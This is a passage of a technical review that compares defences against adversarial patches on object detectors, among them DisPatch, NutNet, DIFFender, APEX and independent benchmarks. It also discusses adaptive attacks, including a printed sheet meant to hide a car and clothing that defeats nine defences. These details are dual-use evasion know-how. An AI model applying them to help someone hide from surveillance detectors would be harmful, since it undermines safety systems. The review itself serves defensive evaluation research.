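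An ordinary attack on the classifier succeeded against DiffPure in 6.0 per cent of cases. The attack built on the public purifier succeeded in 63.6 per cent, although it changed each pixel value by at most 4 steps and took about 2.3 minutes per image. Across the eight purifiers, its success rate ranged from 58.0 to 96.2 per cent. The attacker had the same classifier as the defender, which makes the test easier than attacking a completely unknown system, but this is realistic when a defender places a private purifier in front of a public model.

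Simpler transformations show a similar weakness outside classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested attacks on images of web-shop pages used by an AI shopping agent. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0 per cent against an attacker who didn't know about the compression and 8.3 per cent against one who did. With added noise instead, the figures were 39.6 and 12.1 per cent.

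### Does purification project at all?

A true projection would return the nearest realistic image, but Liu and Wei found that diffusion purifiers move attacked images farther from the clean ones. On average, attacked CIFAR-10 images were 1.08 units from the clean images before purification and 3.64 units after, where 1 unit is the full range of one color value. The distance also grew with a sampler that adds no noise during denoising, from 1.08 to 2.81 units, and in further tests with other attacks and on ImageNet.

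Pixel distance can be misleading, since shifting a picture by one pixel changes many values without changing what it shows. Liu and Wei therefore also used structural similarity (SSIM), which is closer to human perception and gives identical images a score of 1. SSIM fell from 0.97 to 0.80. Chen and Lu found that DiffPure also changes clean images. The ImageNet photographs it returned had an SSIM of 0.73 with the originals, and the texture of fruit and bread had visibly changed. Their masked autoencoder scored 0.93, but they tested its protection only against attackers who didn't adapt to it.

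As a group, the purified images resembled clean images more closely than the attacked ones did, so these results don't mean that purification moves images away from the manifold. A purifier can turn an attacked picture of a dog into a realistic picture of a slightly different dog, which is on the manifold but further from the original.

To explain why this can still help, Liu and Wei held the noise fixed and purified many slightly different versions of the same image. The versions started about 1.00 unit from their centre and ended 0.24 units from a new centre, which was the purified version of the clean image rather than the clean image itself. With fresh noise each time, the outputs spread out to 3.28 units, because each draw of noise produces a different centre.

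They measure the pull with a compression rate,

CR = ‖P(x + η) − P(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

where η is a small change to the image and P is the purifier with its noise fixed. A rate of 0.25 means that a quarter of the change is left. As the number of noise steps rose from 10 to 150, the average rate fell from 0.55 to 0.20, and accuracy against an attacker who knew the noise rose from 0.1 to 35.3 per cent. This is good evidence that compression accounts for the protection that doesn't come from randomness.

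Purification compresses changes to an image unevenly. In a simplified model where the data follow a bell-shaped distribution, one purification step of size h leaves a share 1 − h/σ² of a change, where σ² is the variance of the data in the direction of that change. With h = 0.08, 92 per cent of the change remains in a direction with variance 1, but only 20 per cent remains in a direction with variance 0.1. The data vary most along the manifold, so the purifier shrinks off-manifold changes and leaves on-manifold changes largely intact. Liu and Wei found the same tendency when they followed random changes through a real diffusion model.

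Like projection, a diffusion purifier therefore removes off-manifold changes, but it doesn't return the nearest realistic image. It also offers little protection against on-manifold attacks such as those of Stutz and colleagues.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 by a different method. They added random patterns to images and recorded how each pixel of the purified result changed. If the purifier reversed a change, its output would be the same with and without the pattern, but this happened at relatively few pixels. At many others, the output shifted in the same direction whichever way the input had changed, which suggests that purifiers usually smooth or redirect a change and rarely reverse it. The evidence is indirect because the experiment used random patterns instead of optimised attacks.

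### From faint noise to a printed sheet

Most of these experiments used classifiers and attacks that change every pixel by no more than 4 or 8 steps out of 255. A printed patch changes fewer pixels, but changes them much more. On the scale from −1 to 1, a patch that changes each value by half the full range moves it by 1, about three times the standard deviation of the noise in the earlier example. The patch's pattern is also coarse, so a diffusion model can recover it from a noisy picture just as it can recover a windscreen. Enough noise to hide the patch would probably hide much of the car too, so researchers have had to adapt diffusion defences to patches.

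A purified image must also keep more detail for detection than for classification. A classifier only has to recognise the main object, but a detector also has to find a distant car that covers only a few pixels, which a purifier could easily smooth into the road.

On the other hand, an attacker with a printer has less control than the attackers in these tests, who could set every pixel value exactly. Video may also make the purifier's randomness more useful, because the purifier can draw new noise for each frame and someone hiding a car has to fool the detector in nearly all of them. Ten attempts are more helpful to an attacker who needs only one wrong label.

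## How is projection adapted to patches on detected objects?

DiffPure adds noise to a whole image and then removes it, which does little against a patch. In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried several amounts of noise on a scale from 0 to 1. The patch remained at 0.15 and 0.5, and the image lost its overall structure at 0.7 and 0.9. They also applied DiffPure to ImageNet photographs that a classifier normally labels correctly. The classifier then labelled 65.2 per cent of the clean photographs correctly, and 10.5 per cent of those with a patch.

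Redrawing the whole frame also puts small objects at risk, so most defences for detectors look for the suspect region first and change only that:

x̂ = A · x̃ + (1 − A) · x.

Here x is the camera's frame, x̃ is a replacement for it, and the mask A is 1 at suspect pixels and 0 everywhere else. This is ordinary purification if A is 1 everywhere, and the frame goes to the detector unchanged if A is 0 everywhere. The method now depends on the mask as well as the replacement, since even a perfect generator can't remove a patch that the mask misses.

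### DisPatch step by step

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) regenerates the whole frame but uses only part of the result. It relies on an inpainting model, a diffusion model that fills in missing parts of a picture from their surroundings.

The program resizes the frame to 512 by 512 pixels and divides it into 32 by 32 cells, alternately black and white like a checkerboard. In one pass, it hides the black cells and the model fills them in from the white ones. In another pass, it hides the white cells and the model fills them in from the black ones. The program then combines the filled cells from both passes:

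x̃ = m₀ · D(x; m₀) + m₁ · D(x; m₁),

where D is the inpainting model and the masks m₀ and m₁ mark the hidden cells in each pass. Every cell is hidden exactly once, so two passes regenerate the entire frame.

Next, the program measures the distance between each pixel's original and regenerated colours. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in red, green and blue, with colour values from 0 to 1. The program smooths the resulting map so that isolated pixels matter less, then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to split the pixels into a high-distance group and a low-distance group. It replaces the pixels in the high-distance group with their regenerated versions and keeps the other original pixels.

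A printed sheet usually covers many cells, so about half of it stays visible in each pass, and the model can continue the pattern into the hidden cells. This may explain why Ma and colleagues still saw patch-like patterns in some of the repaired images, although these patterns no longer hid anyone from the detector. The defence can work without recovering what is under the sheet, as long as it disturbs the pattern enough to stop it hiding the person.

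### Two groups in every frame

Suppose a frame has four pixels with distances of 0.03, 0.05, 0.58 and 0.61, and the last two lie on a patch. K-means starts with two centres, say 0.03 and 0.61, and assigns each pixel to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, which gives 0.04 and 0.595. Reassigning the pixels changes nothing, so the method stops. The boundary is halfway between the centres, at about 0.32, and the defence replaces the two patch pixels, whose distances lie above it.

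If the image also contained a second person with a natural-looking patch that the model reproduces well, a pixel on that patch would have a distance of only 0.06. The pixel would fall in the low group, so the defence would leave the second patch in place.

Whether the defence replaces the natural-looking patch depends on what else is in the frame. Without the first patch, the distances are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, and the best split puts 0.05 and 0.06 in the high group, so the defence would replace the natural-looking patch along with a clean pixel. An attacker might therefore protect a subtle patch by leaving a conspicuous one nearby as a decoy, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

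K-means also returns two groups when there is no patch. With clean pixels at 0.03 and 0.05, it puts the one at 0.05 in the high group, and the defence replaces it. This does less harm than deleting the pixel, because the replacement usually looks much like the original. On clean photographs, mean AP rose from 93.9 to 95.1 per cent, while average recall fell from 71.8 to 70.5 per cent. But the split can't show whether a patch is present, since it marks part of every frame as suspect.

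### What DisPatch restores

Ma and colleagues tested hiding attacks on 288 photographs of pedestrians, using three detectors and three kinds of patch. Mean AP under attack was 68.6 per cent without a defence and 89.3 per cent with DisPatch. Natural-looking patches were harder to remove. On YOLOv3, DisPatch raised AP to 90.3 per cent under patches made with Thys and colleagues' method, but only to 84.0 per cent under natural-looking ones.

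The tests of creating attacks, which try to make a detector report objects that aren't there, used 873 photographs of real printed patches. Untargeted attacks, where the false object can be of any class, succeeded in 42.4 per cent of cases without a defence, 24.8 per cent with DisPatch and 25.0 per cent with NutNet, a much faster defence. Regenerating the image with a diffusion model, as DisPatch does, therefore brought almost no extra benefit over NutNet in this test.

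They also filmed a person wearing a printed patch about 30 cm square and selected 600 frames. An attack counted as successful unless the detector gave the person a box with confidence above 0.9, a much stricter requirement than the usual 0.5. DisPatch lowered the attacks' success rate from 80–100 per cent to 17–26 per cent on YOLOv3, and from 36–43 per cent to 0–9 per cent on Faster R-CNN. The results don't show whether the remaining misses occurred in consecutive frames.

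The method takes 0.32 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. A camera at 25 frames per second records eight frames in that time, so Ma and colleagues suggest using the method on recorded footage. Using ten times as many denoising steps took about ten times as long and did not improve AP. In a small test, replacing the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder lowered AP by only about 1 per cent, which suggests that the defence doesn't depend on diffusion.

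Small objects limit how coarse the grid can be. If a cell covers a whole object, the model has only the surroundings as context and may fill the cell with road. Those pixels then change a lot, so the defence may well replace the object with road. A grid of 16 by 16 cells visibly damaged a person's head and feet. A grid of 64 by 64 cells left the model too little context and lowered AP on YOLOv3 under attack from 90.3 to 74.7 per cent. With the standard grid, one cell of a 1920 by 1080 frame covers 60 by 34 pixels, which can be larger than a distant car.

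DisPatch also assumes that the diffusion model was trained on the same images as the detector. In the tests, both were trained on COCO. Ma and colleagues argue that a detector's developer usually controls the training data and can meet this condition. But if the owner of a fixed camera fine-tunes the detector on images of one street, the diffusion model may need the same fine-tuning, and the tests don't show how much protection is lost without it.

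### NutNet

A defender can also use a model of ordinary images to find a patch but not to redraw it. *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) does this with NutNet, an autoencoder with only about 5,000 parameters. NutNet divides a 416 by 416 pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels and rebuilds each one separately. A patch that covers just over 1 per cent of the image can completely fill several blocks, which makes it much easier to detect.

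An autoencoder trained only on clean blocks may learn to copy any input, including a patch. The researchers therefore pasted random noise of different shapes and sizes into some of the training blocks. They trained the network to rebuild clean blocks accurately and to turn the altered ones into noise, so that it would fail to rebuild unfamiliar patterns.

NutNet removes a pixel only if the pixel's own error and the average error in its block are both above fixed thresholds. If both thresholds are 0.2, for example, NutNet removes a pixel with an error of 0.5 when its block's average is 0.3, but keeps it when the average is 0.05. A clean image can therefore pass through unchanged, which would be impossible if NutNet had to find a suspect group in every image.

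NutNet raised average AP across the hiding attacks in the original tests from 49.3 to 72.6 per cent. For creating attacks, where AP measures how reliably the detector reports the false object, it lowered AP from 80.1 to 2.0 per cent. It reduced performance on clean images by 0.4 per cent and made detection about 8 per cent slower.

NutNet covers the patch in grey, so its output isn't a realistic image and the object behind the patch stays partly hidden. Lin, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of this occlusion by varying the patch's size relative to the diagonal of the person's bounding box.

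| Patch height as a share of the diagonal | AP, no defence (%) | AP with NutNet (%) | AP with a plain grey patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32.7 | 76.2 | 79.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 34.4 | 33.4 |

NutNet removed nearly all the effect of the optimised pattern but couldn't undo the effect of covering the person. Inpainting can fill the covered area plausibly, but with made-up details.

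NutNet is also less effective against natural-looking patches. In Ma and colleagues' tests on Faster R-CNN, NutNet raised AP from 51.0 to 85.2 per cent under the ordinary patch, but only from 71.3 to 75.0 per cent under the natural-looking one.

### Attackers who plan for the repair

Both teams tested defence-aware attacks by adding a term to the attacker's objective:

min L(P) + α · d(P, P̃).

L is low when the pattern P hides the person, and d is the distance between the pattern and its regenerated or rebuilt version P̃. The extra term, weighted by α, favours patterns that the defence reproduces accurately and therefore doesn't replace. The table shows Ma and colleagues' results on YOLOv3.

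| Weight α | AP without DisPatch (%) | AP with DisPatch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary attack) | 49.8 | 90.3 |
| 0.5 | 76.1 | 90.8 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 90.4 |

As the weight rose, the patches hid people less effectively even from an undefended detector, and none of them lowered AP with the defence. The NutNet tests gave a similar result, although AP on YOLOv3 with the defence fell from 83.7 per cent under the ordinary patch to 76.9 per cent under one of the defence-aware patches.

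Both teams attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's aims. They compared the gradients of the two terms and found that their inner product was almost always negative, which means that the fastest way to lower one term raises the other. A negative inner product doesn't rule out progress on both, however. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1), their inner product is −0.5, but a small step in the direction (−1, −1) lowers both terms. Attackers already combine conflicting corrections in this way when they optimise a pattern for several viewpoints or detectors.

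A more serious weakness is that these attacks optimise the patch so that the defence doesn't find it, when the attacker only needs the person to stay hidden after the repair. Lin, Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker can't optimise the final result directly, because the step that creates the mask has no usable gradient. But BPDA gets around this obstacle. Neither defence has been tested with such an attack on the complete system, which would be more demanding, so the robustness of both remains uncertain.

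### DIFFender

DIFFender, by Kang and colleagues, uses DiffPure's failure on patches to locate them. At a noise level of about 0.5, the diffusion model restored most of the scene well but restored the patch poorly, and the patch region varied strongly between denoised versions. DIFFender therefore compares two regenerated images, whereas DisPatch compares a regenerated image with the original.

DIFFender adds noise to the picture and denoises it in a single step, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt, then compares the results. It does this three times, averages the differences and marks the regions where they are large. It then smooths and slightly enlarges the mask, and the same diffusion model fills the marked area, guided by another prompt such as "clean". The slow filling step runs only if the comparison finds a suspect region. Kang and colleagues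 used eight attacked images to replace the written prompts with learned ones, so the defence relies on a few examples of attacks.

The evaluation used BPDA and averaged the attack over the defence's random noise, which is a stronger test than optimising patches to go unnoticed. On one ImageNet classifier, the defence raised accuracy from 0.0 to 88.3 per cent under one patch attack and from 8.2 to 71.9 per cent under another. Blacking out the marked area instead of filling it gave 84.0 and 66.8 per cent, so most of the benefit came from finding the patch. Against an attack that uses realistic stickers, accuracy rose only from 39.8 to 53.5 per cent.

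These tests covered classification and face recognition, where the main subject usually fills much of the picture, so the ImageNet results don't show whether DIFFender would preserve small cars in an ordinary street scene. In *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to object detectors that use infrared cameras. Infrared images have less texture, so they added training terms for edges and uneven temperature.

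### Rules for ordinary images

Out-of-distribution smoothing starts from the definition of a projection. In its first version, Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, describe an ideal defence that makes the smallest change needed to turn an input into an ordinary one. In simplified notation, it solves

min v(z, x) over z, subject to c(z) = 0,

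where v measures the distance between two images and c is zero only for ordinary images. In practice, the researchers replaced c with three rules about how patches differ from natural scenes.

One rule blacks out large rectangular areas with a lot of fine detail, unless a depth map shows the edge of a real object there. Another blacks out pixels surrounded by many different, strongly saturated colours. The last rule divides all possible colours into 4,096 bins and allows only the 1,362 bins that were common enough in the training images. It changes any other colour to the nearest allowed one, so it is a true projection, although onto a set of colours rather than realistic images.

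The team tested the rules on 165 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. Mean AP was 44.67 per cent on clean images and 19.33 per cent under attack. The defence raised it to 44.33 per cent under the same attack. Under a defence-aware attack, mean AP with the defence was 38.00 per cent. That attack used a grey patch divided by a white cross to get around the rules on colour and fine detail.

The results provide little evidence about hiding attacks. Without the defence, the attack increased the number of false boxes from 0.81 to 7.2 per image, but the share of objects that the detector missed rose only from 43.7 to 44.9 per cent. A smooth printed pattern in ordinary colours might also satisfy all three rules while hiding a car.

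The colour rule also shows how easily a defence can misclassify new content as an attack. It changed an average of 4,798 ordinary pixels and 2,813 patch pixels per test image, but only 286 ordinary pixels per training image. AP on clean images did not fall, probably because most colour changes were small.

### Finding patches without a manifold model

Many defences look for properties of the patch itself and then smooth or cover the region. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) weakens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) found that LGS does poorly on natural-looking patches, which don't resemble noise. Jedi covers high-entropy regions, so it can fail when entropy doesn't distinguish the patch from the rest of the image.

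SAC, introduced in *Segment and Complete* (2022), uses a network trained on example patches to mark suspect pixels. It then completes the shape of the patch and removes it. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) describes natural-looking patches that get past SAC, possibly because the patches SAC was trained on looked like noise.

*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) needs no such examples. It looks for regions whose content is unrelated to the rest of the scene and whose image properties differ from their surroundings. This took about 30 seconds per image in tests by Zheng and colleagues, far too long for live video. NAPGuard treats the patch as an object to detect, with particular attention to natural-looking patches. It found patches more accurately than the other methods Zheng and colleagues compared, although NutNet was the best defence overall.

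### A zero-shot defence from 2026

Wang, Ni and colleagues presented the defence APEX in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (USENIX Security 2026). They describe it as zero-shot, meaning that it needs no training on patches, but they chose its main settings by comparing how well 625 combinations located patches.

APEX first runs the detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5. This assumes that a patch will push an object's score below 0.5 but rarely below 0.1. The low-confidence boxes kept by this threshold show where to search for a patch, and a small patch takes up a larger share of its box than of the whole frame.

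Within each box, APEX makes two maps. One shows where neighbouring blocks of a blurred image have low mutual information, meaning that one block's pixel values do little to help predict the other's. The other shows where the direction and strength of edges change abruptly. APEX combines the maps and marks the top 15 per cent of values. It then uses a general segmentation model to divide the picture into regions and selects those with at least 70 per cent of their area marked. An inpainting model fills these regions and a narrow border around them.

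In digital tests on YOLOv3, APEX raised mean AP from 38.5 to 90.2 per cent on images with Thys and colleagues' patch, and from 22.5 to 78.6 per cent on images with patches from an image generator. It located 82.4 per cent of the Thys patches but only 62.3 per cent of one kind of natural-looking patch. Abstract paintings, which can look like patches, caused false positives in 27.5 per cent of cases. Posters or murals beside a street might cause similar errors.

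The team also printed a patch 28 cm square and filmed it from 1 and 3 metres. APEX lowered the attack's success rate on YOLOv3 from 29.7 to 3.7 per cent at 1 metre and from 23.4 to 1.9 per cent at 3 metres. Jedi did almost as well. This was a fairly easy test, because the attack failed in more than 70 per cent of cases even without a defence.

The sheet on the side street would be much harder for APEX. The car's average confidence fell to 0.01, so at most about 15 per cent of its scores could reach 0.1, and APEX would often have no box in which to look for the sheet. It could search the whole image instead, but that is less accurate. When Wang, Ni and colleagues left out the box step, mean AP under Thys and colleagues' patch was 82.6 per cent instead of 88.5.

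They also optimised patches to disrupt the boxes and both maps, and report that APEX restored AP to nearly the level it reached under ordinary attacks. As in the tests of DisPatch and NutNet, these optimised patches targeted the signals used to find the patch rather than the detector's final output after inpainting.

APEX takes 6.9 to 9.2 seconds per image on one GPU. Spreading the images over eight GPUs reduces the average to 1.2 seconds per image, but a camera running at 25 frames per second records 30 frames in that time.

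## How do patch defences fare in independent tests?

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose the patches, detectors and settings for its first tests, so results from different papers are hard to compare. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested 11 published defences under common conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, most of them designed to hide people, and pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, producing 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. In the main comparison, which covered nine of the defences, the attacker knew the detector's parameters but didn't know about the defence.

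The table gives AP for people, out of 100. The third column shows the result for each defence's worst combination of patch and detector.

| Defence | Mean AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack | AP on clean images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | 32 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.5 |
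| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.8 |
| Adyolo | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.4 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12 |

(Adyolo teaches the detector to recognise patches as an extra class of object, and Zmask looks for unusually strong responses inside the network.)

NutNet and DIFFender both rely on a generative model of images, yet they finished first and last. Using such a model is therefore a poor guide to how well a defence will work. The top three defences are too close to rank. NAPGuard had the highest mean AP on five of the detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. On YOLOv7, NutNet and DIFFender lowered mean AP from 65.14 without a defence to 63.66 and 56.53 respectively, while the other seven defences all raised it.

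DIFFender came last, but its published code was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts from the description in the paper. A better implementation might score higher and run faster.

The defences probably helped less than the undefended AP of 30.74 suggests. Zheng and colleagues also report results for five of the attacks separately. Averaged over these five, AP is 51.9 without a defence, 76.5 with NutNet and 59.7 with DIFFender. The defended averages are close to those in the table, but the undefended average is 21 points higher, so 30.74 can't be an average over the same attacks. On these five attacks, NutNet raised AP by about 25 points, compared with 46 in the table, and DIFFender raised it by about 8, compared with 25.

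### Which defences could keep up with video?

A camera at 25 frames per second leaves a defence 40 milliseconds to process each frame. SAC took 44 milliseconds, Adyolo 62 and NutNet 71, so each could process every second frame on the benchmark's hardware. A faster processor might let them process every frame. NAPGuard and Zmask could process roughly two frames per second. DIFFender could process about one frame in 300 and PAD one in 800, which restricts them to recorded footage or occasional checks.

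NutNet was the only one of the three fast defences that was also among the most effective. However, it makes detection less accurate on clean images. Its inventors reported a loss of 0.4 per cent, but in the benchmark AP fell by 3.3 points, and by more than 8 on YOLOv7.

### Natural-looking patches

The benchmark includes the dog patches by Hu, Kung and colleagues and diffusion-generated pictures of a Pomeranian. Under the dog patches, DIFFender lowered AP by 5.97 points, from 73.48 to 67.51. It also lowered AP by 6.15 points on images without any patch, so it probably degraded the picture and left most of the attack in place. Other defences raised AP slightly, NutNet by 7.02 points and PAD by 9.67.

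Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of defending against natural-looking patches to their data distribution, which differs from that of ordinary patches. Earlier researchers had suggested that natural-looking patches evade defences because they contain less conspicuous fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues measured the detail and found hardly any difference. Their evidence for the distribution explanation is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the FID was 57 between two ordinary designs and 149 between an ordinary design and the dog patches. The dog patches would therefore look unlike those that a defence trained on ordinary patches has learned to detect.

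This explanation fits SAC, which learned from example patches, but not NutNet and DIFFender, which model ordinary images. The overlap (IoU) between the area SAC marked and the true patch fell from 21 per cent for one ordinary design to less than 0.1 per cent for the dog patches. For the same designs, the overlap rose from 18 to 39 per cent with NutNet and from 8 to 14 per cent with DIFFender.

The dog patches weren't closer to clean images either. Their FID in the same comparison was 159, versus 91 for Thys and colleagues' design. FID is a rough guide for sets with so little variety, but this result doesn't support the idea that the dog patches get past a model of the data manifold by lying nearer to it.

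A simpler reason for the small gains is that natural-looking patches are weak attacks. Under these patches, AP was above 70 without any defence, compared with about 93 on clean images, so a perfect defence could have gained only about 20 points. Under Thys and colleagues' patch, it could have gained 59 points. PAD recovered similar shares of the lost AP in both cases, about half under the dog patches and 59 per cent under Thys and colleagues' patch. NutNet recovered 37 and 65 per cent, but the 3 points it loses on any image are a larger fraction of the AP it could regain under the dog patches.

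### A different ranking

*False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the same defences and found a very different result for NutNet. The tests used 11 patches on Faster R-CNN, DETR and a small version of YOLOv8. Compared with no defence, NutNet lowered AP in 22 of the 33 combinations of patch and detector, while PAD raised it in all 33.

Weak attacks explain only part of this. One patch was strong enough to cut Faster R-CNN's AP from 97.1 on clean images to 51.6, and with NutNet the AP was still only 51.3. NutNet marked at least half the area of another patch in only 8 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for a flower-shaped patch.

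Jing and colleagues also counted images in which a defence marked a noticeable area that wasn't part of the patch. With the flower patch, this happened in 99.65 per cent of images for NutNet, 87.5 per cent for PAD and 5.9 per cent for SAC. The defences removed faces and shop windows, for example. Such removals may hardly change AP for people, but someone reviewing surveillance footage would lose important information.

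This test isn't fully independent, because some of the same researchers invented PAD and the paper proposes a new defence that beat all five. Zheng and colleagues, who had no defence of their own in the comparison, also found that NutNet tends to mistake the background for a patch. NutNet's first place therefore seems to depend on the choice of patches, and its false alarms are the more reliable finding.

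### Does a realistic repair help?

Inpainting the area a defence has marked, unlike filling it with a single colour, moves the image back towards the data manifold. Zheng and colleagues tried black, grey and inpainted fillings with each defence and found little difference overall, though black did better than grey and inpainting helped only some defences.

Jing and colleagues found a larger benefit from realistic filling with their own defence, in which a language model that can interpret images locates the patch. Under two of the patches, AP was about 79 when they painted the area black and about 92 when a diffusion model redrew it. Under two others, redrawing added only 1.5 and 3.6 points. Their defence located patches much more accurately than the older defences did, which may be why realistic filling helped more, since it can't make up for a marked area that misses the patch or covers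 much of the scene.

### Retraining on more patches

Learned defences can improve a lot when trained on more varied examples. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on 60 per cent of their images, and AP rose by an average of 15.09 points. Most of the test patches came from the same attacks as the training patches, but two designs, one imitating an "invisibility cloak" and the other Xu and colleagues' T-shirt pattern, were new to the defences.

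| Defence | Cloak, before | Cloak, after | T-shirt, before | T-shirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 | 71.29 | 34.27 | 64.47 |
| Adyolo | 18.29 | 22.36 | 8.19 | 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 | 73.16 | 50.21 | 70.89 |

Much of the average improvement comes from SAC's gain on the cloak, without which the average would be 12.5 points. Even so, the gains for SAC and NAPGuard on unseen patches are good evidence that the original versions had learned to recognise too narrow a range of patches.

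More training data doesn't always help. Retraining NAPGuard on the 1,011 photographs in APRICOT lowered its AP from 52.21 to 43.85 on the cloak and from 50.21 to 41.27 on the T-shirt pattern. Zheng and colleagues don't report how the retrained defences perform when an attacker optimises a new patch against them.

### Printed patches in front of a phone

Zheng and colleagues also tested 30 kinds of patch physically. They took 540 frames with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and from angles up to 90 degrees to either side. Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well here too. Within about 30 degrees of the front, where the camera sees most of the patch, their AP was 30 to 50 per cent lower than at other angles. The defences worked better in brighter light, and the attacks grew weaker with distance.

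PAD was the exception, performing worse than many of the other defences because it often misclassified people as patches and removed them. This problem might go unnoticed in tests that use only the usual photo datasets.

The test has only 18 frames for each patch, and its three distances and five light levels already make 15 combinations before counting changes in angle. The results are therefore useful for general trends but can't show which defence is best against a particular patch. The frames also come from a phone at close range, not from a camera looking down from a pole or a tenth-floor window.

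### Attackers who know the defence

When Zheng and colleagues optimised patches with knowledge of each defence, SAC failed easily and LGS was also vulnerable. PAD, Zmask and Jedi stayed fairly robust. Patches that avoided the signs Zmask and Jedi use to detect them were weaker attacks. DIFFender withstood patches optimised against it better than NutNet withstood those optimised against NutNet.

Zheng and colleagues attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model, which makes an attack harder to optimise. This is a reason to doubt the result, because DiffPure also looked strong until researchers found better attacks. For DIFFender and four other defences, including NutNet, Zheng and colleagues reused the defence-aware attack from each defence's own paper. They therefore repeated the original tests on new images and detectors, but did not search for stronger attacks.

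DIFFender also raised AP by only about 8 points against attackers who didn't know about it, so even an attack that removed all of this benefit would lower AP only slightly. DIFFender is most likely hard to attack, but there is no good evidence yet that it is sound.

PAD's result has a similar weakness. Its segmentation step gives an attacker no usable gradient, so the researchers instead made patches that blended in with their surroundings. PAD may be robust, or this indirect attack may have been too weak.

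Optical flow methods, which estimate how each part of a picture moves between two frames, are a stricter test of LGS than detectors because they need more exact image detail. *Detection Defenses*, by Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, combined seven flow methods with LGS and with a related defence that inpaints the suspect area. Both defences made the estimates worse on clean frames and made six of the seven methods less robust to patches. With LGS, one accurate method's average error on clean frames rose from 0.61 to 1.55 pixels. Scheurer and colleagues attribute the damage to the defences destroying image detail all over the frame. LGS also harmed detection on clean images, lowering AP by 6 points in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark.

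Two of the 11 defences offer a mathematical guarantee that holds even against stronger attacks, up to a stated number and size of patches. The guarantee reduces accuracy. In a separate test with one patch per person on YOLOv3, the two defences reached an AP of 68.5 and 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet. One of them also becomes exponentially slower as the number of patches grows.

### Larger patches

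Most tests use a patch whose edge is a fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied this size in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* when they tested feature norm clipping (FNC), which limits how strongly any small region can affect the detector. At the standard size, Faster R-CNN's AP was 37.3 without the defence and at least 53 with it, even under patches optimised against the defence.

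FNC's benefit shrank as the patch grew and disappeared at 1.5 times the edge length, where a defence-aware patch lowered AP about as far with FNC as an ordinary patch did without it. AP with FNC stayed above 60 at every size against patches made without knowledge of the defence. The experiment covers only one defence, but it shows that a result at one patch size may not hold at another.

Zheng and colleagues found that when patches were larger, defences that remove the patch located them more accurately but restored less AP, probably because of the occlusion seen in the NutNet tests.

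An attacker with a car has room for a larger pattern. The A0 sheet on the side street covers about 1 square metre, roughly an eighth of a 4.5 by 1.8 metre car seen from above. A standard patch covers a similar share of a person's bounding box if the box is 2.5 times as tall as it is wide. A patch with edges 1.5 times as long covers about a quarter of the box.

### Clothes that defeat nine defences

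A large pattern is easier to wear than to carry on a board. Zhang and colleagues printed patterned shirts and trousers and filmed two people turning in a circle while wearing them. They counted an attack as successful if none of the boxes Faster R-CNN drew around the person had both a confidence and an IoU above 0.5. The table gives the success rate in per cent for clothes made against the undefended detector and for a set made to defeat several defences.

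| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made to defeat several defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training | 5.47 | 64.84 |
| IDBD (entropy and sharp gradients) | 25.00 | 69.53 |
| UDF (a trained frame around the image) | 72.66 | 81.25 |
| LGS | 28.12 | 82.81 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 87.50 |
| APE (unusual features) | 92.19 | 94.53 |
| SAC | 96.09 | 96.09 |
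| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| FNC | 95.31 | 98.44 |

One set of clothes hid its wearers from all nine defended detectors in most frames. SAC and NAPGuard made no difference, although NAPGuard was among the best in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. Adversarial training did best, even though the detector had trained only on images with faint changes to every pixel. It stopped almost all the clothes designed without knowledge of it, but a set designed against it succeeded in 76.56 per cent of frames.

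All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from 128 frames. Small differences between defences therefore mean little, but the defences' overall failure is far too large to be chance. The attack's success rate from the front was above 80 per cent against every defence. As with earlier garments, the rate was lowest from the side. It stayed above 20 per cent against every defence at every distance tested.

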